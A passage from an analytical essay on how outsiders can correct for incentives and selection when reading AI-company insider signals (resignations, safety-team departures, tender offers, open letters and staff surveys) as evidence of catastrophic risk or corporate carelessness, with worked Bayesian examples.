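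Moves like these can even lower the average at both companies. If the employee at 15% leaves the group of ten for a company whose staff average 20%, the first group's average falls from 10% to 9.4%, and the second company's falls too because 15% is below its average. Asking the same people over time, wherever they work, avoids mistaking these moves for changes of opinion.

### One resignation among thousands

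Employees who are satisfied with their company's approach to safety rarely say so publicly, and newspapers would be unlikely to report it if they did. Most people who leave also do so quietly. Outsiders therefore hear mainly about the few who leave with a public warning. In a large company, at least one such departure can be almost certain even if each employee is unlikely to leave that way.

If each of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees has a chance s of resigning publicly over safety in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one such resignation is

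1 − (1 − s)^5,300

| Chance that a given employee resigns publicly | Expected number | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.3 | 99.5% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.53 | 41% | 0.02% |

Ten times as many people are willing to resign at the higher rate as at the lower one. Yet at the higher rate we are only about 2.4 times as likely to learn that somebody resigned, but more than 2,000 times as likely to learn that at least five people did. A count of resignations is therefore far more useful than a single dramatic case.

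One resignation in a year also leaves the underlying rate very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 950 to 1 in 210,000. Even a precise rate would measure how many people are willing to quit in public rather than how many are afraid.

### The person who acts first

The people who do go public are also likely to hold unusual opinions. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied situations in which any member of a group can take some step alone and everyone wants what is best for the world. Each person estimates how much good the step would do, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the step is actually harmful, and p is the chance that one person wrongly thinks it is good, the chance that at least one of N people takes it is

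1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the harm equals the standard deviation of the errors in people's estimates. Then p, the chance that any one person acts, is about 16%. The chance that somebody acts is 58% with five people and 97% with twenty. This happens even though nobody is selfish or biased and the group's average estimate is about right, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize's value.

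One of the three philosophers' examples is Joseph Rotblat, who realized in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off an explosive chain reaction and at first resolved to tell nobody. Other physicists had probably made the same discovery and also kept quiet. When war broke out he confided in colleagues, and by this account he alone triggered Britain's atomic bomb project. He later decided he had overestimated the danger of a German bomb.

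People who publicly warn about AI tend to have an unusually high opinion of what a warning would achieve, and often an unusually high estimate of the danger. If Anthropic's staff had the same spread of views as the researchers in the 2023 survey, about 265 of them would put the risk at 70% or more without having seen any confidential company information. We should therefore expect a few terrified employees at any large AI company, whether or not the typical employee is frightened.

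Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should imagine a vote among everyone who could take the same step, and act only if they think the majority would approve. They can also require stronger reasons to act when many others could have acted and didn't. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people who adjust for others' inaction in this way largely avoid the problem. Outsiders usually don't know whether a particular insider did so.

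Some people whom many now admire would have stayed silent if they had followed this advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, though most officials with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues discuss this case and answer that people may remember the unilateral acts that turned out well and forget the others. They add that where other pressures hold people back too much, the curse may bring the number of such acts closer to the right level. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes a still more favorable view of acting alone. Frontier AI companies have many such pressures, including shares, confidentiality agreements and the fear of dismissal, which all discourage warnings. So although the curse is a good reason to doubt that someone who speaks out is typical, it is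 weak evidence that insiders warn too often.

Outsiders can partly test for the curse by looking at how colleagues react. If Jacob Coxon's view had been extreme, we would expect his colleagues to say he was exaggerating. Instead Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called his account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg, and Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks also backed him. But the people who replied had also chosen to speak, and a colleague who disagreed had good reasons not to argue publicly about extinction two months before a stock market listing.

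The curse also applies to building AI. If several groups can each develop a dangerous system and only one has to go ahead, the group most optimistic about its own safety methods is likely to go first. The founders of frontier AI companies are therefore probably more confident than other experts that their involvement helps, even if they are just as worried about the technology.

### Which messages spread

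Open letters distort opinion in the opposite direction from resignations, because a letter has to suit its most cautious signers to attract more than a thousand signatures. Mowshowitz praises "Pacing the Frontier" for asking governments only to prepare to slow AI down and for not spelling out the worst dangers. Nate Soares, who thinks extinction is likely, complained that it was "softpedaling" and that engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge would collapse would never begin by praising the commutes it might allow. Comparing the letter with Coxon's post therefore means comparing wording that many people could accept with the words of one person who had decided to quit.

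The two sources also overlap. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list saved on the day the letter came out, with 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The named signers include Coxon, Hubinger, Carlsmith and Jan Leike. An outsider who treats the letter, Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's post as three separate pieces of evidence is partly counting the same people again.

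Luck affects which message reaches the public. Lichtenberg points out that one early post can spread widely because an algorithm promoted it at the right moment, while a nearly identical post gets little attention.

Repetition may also influence what people hear from AI systems. In November 2026 Kauk put the first question from the 2023 survey to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran only from 3.5% to 15.8%. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned experts, researchers, surveys or the like. Kauk thinks the models are probably echoing published estimates, so someone who asks several chatbots may get the impression of a consensus that human experts don't share.

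### Known and missing denominators

Outsiders can't turn a list of warnings into a rate without knowing how many people could have given one. The table combines Trask's figures with the retention rates SignalFire published in 2025. The last column assumes that staff leave at a steady pace and that SignalFire's rates for recruits apply to everyone.

| Company | Staff on LinkedIn, July 2026 | Signed the letter | Recruits still there after two years | Implied departures a year |
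|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 (9.8%) | 80% | About 590, or 11% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 (3.3%) | 67% | About 1,900, or 18% |
| Google's AI staff | 10,219 | 199 (1.9%) | 78% | About 1,190, or 12% |

All these numbers are rough. LinkedIn listed more people at Anthropic in July than press reports did in November, even though the company was growing, so the two sources must count staff differently. Trask counted signers on the letter's first day, and more people signed later.

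On these figures, about 3,700 people leave the three companies each year. In 2026 only a handful of departures, roughly one in a thousand, came with a public warning about catastrophe. The most prominent were Coxon's and David Robinson's. Most of the others probably left for ordinary reasons, such as a better offer, but nobody has asked them all, and some may have been as frightened as Coxon.

Ordinary turnover at these rates is a poor explanation for the shrinking of OpenAI's safety staff in 2024, from about 30 people to 16 by Kokotajlo's count. At Meta, the closest match in SignalFire's data to an ordinary large technology company, about 20% of recruits leave each year. At OpenAI's own rate of 18%, a group of 30 would normally lose five or six people in a year. If they had decided independently, the chance of losing 14 or more would have been about 1 in 3,000. They didn't decide independently,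 since colleagues often follow a respected leader who leaves, but even so, something about that group or its treatment made people leave.

Outsiders lack several totals needed to interpret who joins, leaves and speaks up. They don't know how many qualified people refuse to apply to frontier AI companies on principle, or how many turn down an offer because they think the danger is exaggerated. They also lack current, comparable figures for the size and turnover of each company's safety staff, and they don't know how many employees read the letter and decided not to sign. Mowshowitz thinks the organizers concentrated on senior people, so many of the 96% who hadn't signed on the first day may never have received an invitation.

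The most useful missing figure is the spread of risk estimates among all staff at a frontier AI company, including those who never post about risk. An outside body could collect these estimates anonymously every year and keep asking people after they leave. It would need a response rate much higher than 15% and questions that specify a fixed period and a clearly defined outcome, since small changes in wording can double the estimates.

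## A worked correction for incentives and selection

Until someone collects those estimates, outsiders have to work with resignations, share sales and letters. They can correct for much of the distortion by following the same five steps each time.

1. State the rival hypotheses, and how likely each one seemed before the act.
2. Estimate how likely the act was under each hypothesis, given what the person stood to gain or lose.
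3. Adjust for how the act came to notice, including similar acts that nobody would have reported and people who had the chance to act and didn't.
4. Discount for people who influenced one another or reacted to the same event.
5. Multiply the starting odds by the likelihood ratio that remains.

An outsider needs to do a separate calculation for each question. For catastrophic risk, the examples below compare a world in which the chance of catastrophe within 20 years is about 10% (high risk) with one in which it is about 1% (low risk). For carelessness, they compare a company that often neglects its own safety commitments with one that mostly keeps them. The examples assume a starting probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, for both high risk and carelessness. The counts of people and shares come from earlier sections. Every figure for how people would behave is an assumption, which readers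 can replace with their own.

### One resignation before vesting

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested. Assume that 30% of staff are frightened if the risk is high and 15% if it is low, since some people would fear even a fairly safe technology. Assume also that a frightened employee is ten times as likely as a calm one to resign publicly before vesting. The likelihood ratio for any given employee is then

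(0.30 × 10 + 0.70 × 1) / (0.15 × 10 + 0.85 × 1) = 3.7 / 2.35 = 1.57

A larger sacrifice would add little, because resigning can't be stronger evidence of danger than the employee's fear is. Even if only frightened employees ever resigned this way, the ratio would be 0.30/0.15, or 2.

Outsiders heard about Coxon because his post went viral, so the ratio of 1.57, which would be right if they had picked him in advance and watched him, is too high. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how calls for a slowdown from the companies' chief executives then drew still more attention to the subject. Outsiders would probably have heard about anyone at a frontier AI company who did the same. If such resignations happen once every two years on average when the risk is low, and 1.57 times as often when it is high, the chance of at least one in a given year is 39% or 54% respectively, and the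 ratio falls to 1.4. The estimated probability of high catastrophic risk then rises from 20% to 26%.

For carelessness, we assume employees are 1.5 times as likely to resign this way from a careless company as from a careful one. The same adjustment for notice lowers this ratio to 1.34. But Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. If we also assume that people who leave a careless company are only 70% as likely to say this as people who leave a careful one, the ratio becomes 0.94 and the estimated probability of carelessness falls from 20% to 19%.

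The next table changes one assumption at a time in the sum for catastrophic risk.

| Assumption | Main value | Range tried | Resulting estimate of high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 20% | 5% to 50% | 7% to 58% |
| Share of staff frightened if the risk is low | 15% | 30% to 10% | 20% to 28% |
| Such resignations per year if the risk is low | 0.5 | 2 to 0.1 | 22% to 28% |
| How many times as likely frightened staff are to resign | 10 | 3 to 30 | 23% to 27% |

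The starting estimate affects the result far more than anything about the resignation does. The next most important input is the proportion of insiders who would be frightened even if the risk were low. If that proportion is 30%, the same as when the risk is high, the resignation leaves the estimate unchanged at 20%. This is the skeptics' argument about a shared creed, expressed in numbers, and more detail about the shares Coxon gave up could not answer it.

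### A cluster of exits from one safety team

By Daniel Kokotajlo's count, about 14 of the roughly 30 people who worked on AGI safety at OpenAI had left by August 2024. Assume that a careful company would lose 18% of such a group in a year, which matches OpenAI's ordinary turnover, and that a careless one would lose 45%. Each departure is then 2.5 times as likely at a careless company as at a careful one (0.45/0.18), and each decision to stay is 0.67 times as likely (0.55/0.82). Multiplying these ratios for all 30 people gives about 625, which would make carelessness almost certain.

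That would be correct only if 30 people had made up their minds separately. A standard correction is the effective sample size,

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of people and r is the correlation between any two of them, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always agree. The formula gives the number of independent people whose average opinion would be equally precise. It is only a rule of thumb for yes-or-no decisions such as resigning. If r is 0.3 (an assumption), 30 colleagues count as 3.1 independent people. Reducing the evidence in the same proportion means raising 625 to the power of 3.1/30, which gives 1.9. The estimate of carelessness rises from 20% to 33%. It would rise to 57% with an r of 0.1, and to 27% with an r of 0.5.

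The same exits are much weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because safety researchers who think the danger is great have a good reason to stay. This example assumes that 22% of safety researchers would leave in a year if the risk is high and 18% if it is low. After the same discount, the ratio is 1.2 and the estimate rises from 20% to 24%. One cluster of resignations therefore moves the estimate of carelessness by about 13 points and the estimate of catastrophic risk by about 4.

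The count is somewhat suspect because it came from a former employee who had resigned in protest. If only 11 people had left, the ratio for carelessness would drop from 1.9 to 1.3. An exact count would improve this estimate as much as any refinement of the method.

### An undersold tender offer

In October 2025, OpenAI's current and former staff sold only 64% of the shares the company allowed them to sell. The earlier example assumed that 90% of calm employees and 80% of frightened ones keep most of their shares. If the same holds here, and 30% of staff are frightened when the risk is high and 15% when it is low, then 87% of all staff keep most of their shares in the first case and 88.5% in the second. Each person who keeps most of their shares therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 0.98 for high risk over low risk.

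These employees saw the same price and had heard the same talk of a stock market listing, so I assume an r of 0.2. As n grows, the effective sample size approaches 1/r, so even thousands of employees would count as no more than five independent ones. Five such ratios multiply to 0.92, which lowers the estimate of high catastrophic risk from 20% to 19%. Even this change is probably too large, since it leaves out more than 600 people who did sell. The news also reached the public through someone familiar with the sale, along with a flattering explanation.

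A company can neglect safety for years without hurting its share price, so the offer is hardly better evidence about carelessness. If we assume that 60% of such offers fall short at careful companies and 57% at careless ones, the likelihood ratio of careless to careful is 0.95.

Staff decisions at a tender offer are more useful for judging what staff expect of the share price. If an offer is undersubscribed 70% of the time when staff expect a large rise and 35% of the time when they don't, an outsider who started at 50% should, after seeing an undersubscribed offer, put the chance that staff expected a large rise at 67%. OpenAI's valuation did rise by 70% within a year.

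### A letter with 1,100 signatures

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter asked only for tools to slow AI down, which people with very different fears could support. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers and said that "they don't want a pause". We therefore assume that each independent signature is only 1.1 times as likely if the risk is high as if it is low. The table shows how much evidence 1,100 signatures provide at different values of r.

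| Correlation r (assumed) | Effective number of opinions | Multiplier on the odds | Estimate of high risk, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,100 | About 10^45 | Practically 100% |
| 0.01 | 92 | About 6,300 | 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 6.5 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.6 | 39% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.6 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.2 | 23% |

Most of the change comes at very low correlations, which nobody can measure precisely. More signatures wouldn't help, because at a correlation of 0.1, a letter with 2,200 signatures would still count as ten independent opinions.

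Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, told Nolan that agreement among staff at bitter rivals was striking and deserved attention. This supports a low r, since people at competing companies have different managers and own shares in different companies. But the letter came out just after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which alarmed people at all the companies at once. The chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed, which made signing safer for their staff and perhaps expected. Both are reasons to put r at 0.1 or higher.

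Signers' explanations could help narrow the range. The letter's website carries 76 personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI that builds better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, while Laura Weidinger of Google wrote about governance and the public interest. If most comments had described the same fear in the same words, r would look higher. But such varied motives also make a signature a vague sign of any one belief.

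The table also leaves out everyone who didn't sign. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI teams, roughly 4% of staff signed on the first day. Suppose that every employee had seen the letter, and that 4.4% would sign if the risk is high and 4% if it is low. An effective sample of ten people is too small to detect that difference, and the multiplier for the whole staff is almost exactly 1. Organizers also choose when to publish, and would probably not have published a letter with only 50 signatures. Since many employees may never have been invited to sign, the right multiplier is between 1 and 2.6. The results below assume 1.3 for catastrophic risk and, because the letter accused no company of anything, only 1.05 for carelessness.

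### The four results together

The ranges in brackets come from changing the most doubtful assumption in each case.

| Observation | Multiplier for catastrophic risk | 20% becomes | Multiplier for carelessness | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One resignation before vesting | 1.4 | 26% (22–28%) | 0.94 | 19% (14–23%) |
| Exits from one safety team | 1.2 | 24% (20–29%) | 1.9 | 33% (27–57%) |
| Undersold tender offer | 0.92 | 19% (17–20%) | 0.95 | 19% (18–20%) |
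| Letter with 1,100 signatures | 1.3 | 25% (20–39%) | 1.05 | 21% (20–22%) |

Multiplying the four ratios for catastrophic risk gives about 2, which would raise the estimate from 20% to 34%. But the observations aren't independent, because Coxon and some of the people who had left OpenAI's safety staff also signed the letter. If the four observations have an assumed correlation of 0.3, they count as about two independent ones, and the estimate rises only to 27%. Nolan thought the endorsements from Coxon's colleagues set Coxon's resignation apart from earlier ones, and an outsider could add them as a fifth observation. But they were a response to Coxon's post, so they should be discounted even more.

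The ratios for carelessness shouldn't be combined this way, because Coxon left Anthropic, while the exits and the tender offer were at OpenAI.

### Staff surveys inside risk reports

Frontier AI companies already survey their staff and use the answers as evidence of safety. Anthropic relied mainly on such a survey in its February 2026 risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey, which sixteen employees took. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 45%.

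Anthropic reported that none of the sixteen participants believed the model met the threshold, but five had given a different answer at first. Anthropic had messaged those five to clarify what they meant before reporting the result, and one of them had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that the company had pressed people hard, though it received only summaries of the conversations. Rechecking only the alarming answers will correct employees who overrated the model and miss those who underrated it. Staff also read in the survey's opening line that their answers would help rule a higher risk level in or out, and one table of questions covered abilities "that we don't expect to see".

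METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if the company's report had been its only evidence. It agreed in the end because of its own tests, and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research. Sixteen colleagues are also a small sample, equivalent to four independent people if r is 0.2. METR's suggested fixes would take little effort: more participants, neutral wording, a record of how long each person had used the model, and either an option below 1% or freedom to enter any percentage.

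Larger surveys have had a different problem. According to The Decoder, Anthropic asked 130 employees in March 2026 how much its Mythos Preview model increased their output, and the median answer was four times. The company thought the true figure was lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that staff may have reported a general impression rather than the increase in output they were asked about. It proposes that an outside body run the same survey at every company, and emphasizes the answers of employees who understand exactly what each measure of speed means.

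People who know about this bias may be less prone to it. METR (2026) asked respondents by what factor AI changed the value of their work. They estimated 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they were thinking of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

Insiders were still right about the direction. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that nobody should have been surprised by METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, since people at the companies had been saying so publicly. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Outsiders would have done well to believe insiders that progress was speeding up without adopting the figures in their surveys.

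### Surveys run by outsiders

An outside survey can avoid many of these faults, but its value depends heavily on how many people answer. Suppose 30% of respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. If 80% of staff responded, the share of all staff who hold that view must be between 24% and 44%. If only 15% responded, it could be anywhere from under 5% to almost 90%.

It helps to ask people why they stay out of a sample. METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of the software developers it studied had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. These were the tasks on which AI would have helped most, so METR could treat its estimate of the benefit as a likely lower bound. Asking a few questions of employees who decline a survey, or of people who have just left, could show the direction of an otherwise unknown bias.

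A staff survey would need both an open question and one that asks for probabilities, to show what people fear and how much. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) used an open question to test whether a debate dominated by a few powerful voices reflected researchers' opinions. Respondents could raise any worry, but the team had to sort thousands of answers into categories by hand, as Karanam explains, and got no probabilities.

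Employees with millions of dollars in unvested shares may not trust a promise of anonymity. Randomized response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, protects them even if the answers leak. In one version, each employee privately tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. No individual "yes" is incriminating. If 60% of staff say yes, about 50 points come from the coin, so the share of yeses among those who answered truthfully is about 10/50, or 20%. This method is less precise than a direct question. With 1,000 employees, its margin of error is about 6 points either way, compared with 2.5 for a direct question.

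Researchers can also pay for honesty. They can pay forecasters more for accurate predictions about events that will soon be settled, such as whether a model will pass a test next quarter, but nobody could be paid for correctly forecasting extinction. Researchers can get around this with Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, in which they ask people for their own answer and for a guess at how others will answer. They then reward answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted, and under certain conditions this makes telling the truth people's best strategy.

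In 2012 Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec reported using this method to ask more than 2,000 American psychologists about dubious research practices. For some, the size of a donation to charity depended on how highly the method scored their answers for truthfulness. In that group 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of those without the incentive. The method probably drew out some admissions that a plain survey would have missed. But at an AI company, fear of losing one's job could easily outweigh a small donation, so employees would need anonymity as well as payment.

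### Audits, exit counts and pledges

In its autumn investigation of Anthropic, METR could compare what staff said with what the company had measured. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR still lacked unrestricted access to the company's systems. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which they wouldn't if a company left evidence out without saying so.

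A cheaper option would be for a company to state each year how many safety staff it had in January, how many joined, moved to other teams or left, and how many of those who left still held unvested shares. These exit counts would replace the doubtful count in the example above. A company could make the figures look better by giving people new job titles, so an auditor would need to check them against payroll records. California will publish yearly summaries of employees' protected reports, which could serve a similar purpose if they include how many people were entitled to report.

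*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a more ambitious signal, a pledge by researchers to walk out together once a set condition is met, with a public indicator of how close that condition is. The effort would begin with a survey and might cover seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Someone who believes resigning alone would achieve nothing could still sign, so a pledge might reveal fears that ordinary resignations don't. But signing requires little sacrifice while the condition is remote, and an employee with a large grant might sign only because the walkout seems unlikely to happen.

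The last table ranks these signals by how much they should move an outsider who has made the assumptions above.

| Signal, most informative first | Information about catastrophic risk | Information about carelessness | Likely direction of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated anonymous survey of all staff by an outside body, with a high response rate | Moderate | Large | Slightly too alarming, if worried staff answer more often |
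| Outside evaluator with access to private data | Moderate, mostly about the next year or two | Large | Too reassuring, if the company withholds the worst evidence |
| No reports through a protected channel that staff know and trust | Small | Large | Too reassuring, if some staff still fear reprisals |
| Exits from a safety team of known size | Small | Moderate | Too alarming if critics do the counting, too reassuring if the company does |
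| One public resignation before vesting | Small | Small, unless the person alleges something specific | Too alarming, because satisfied colleagues stay quiet |
| Letter with many signatures | Small | Almost none | Too alarming about how many agree, too mild about what the most worried believe |
| Company's own staff survey in a risk report | Small | Small | Too reassuring |
| Undersold tender offer | Almost none | Almost none | Too reassuring, because staff may only be waiting for a better price |
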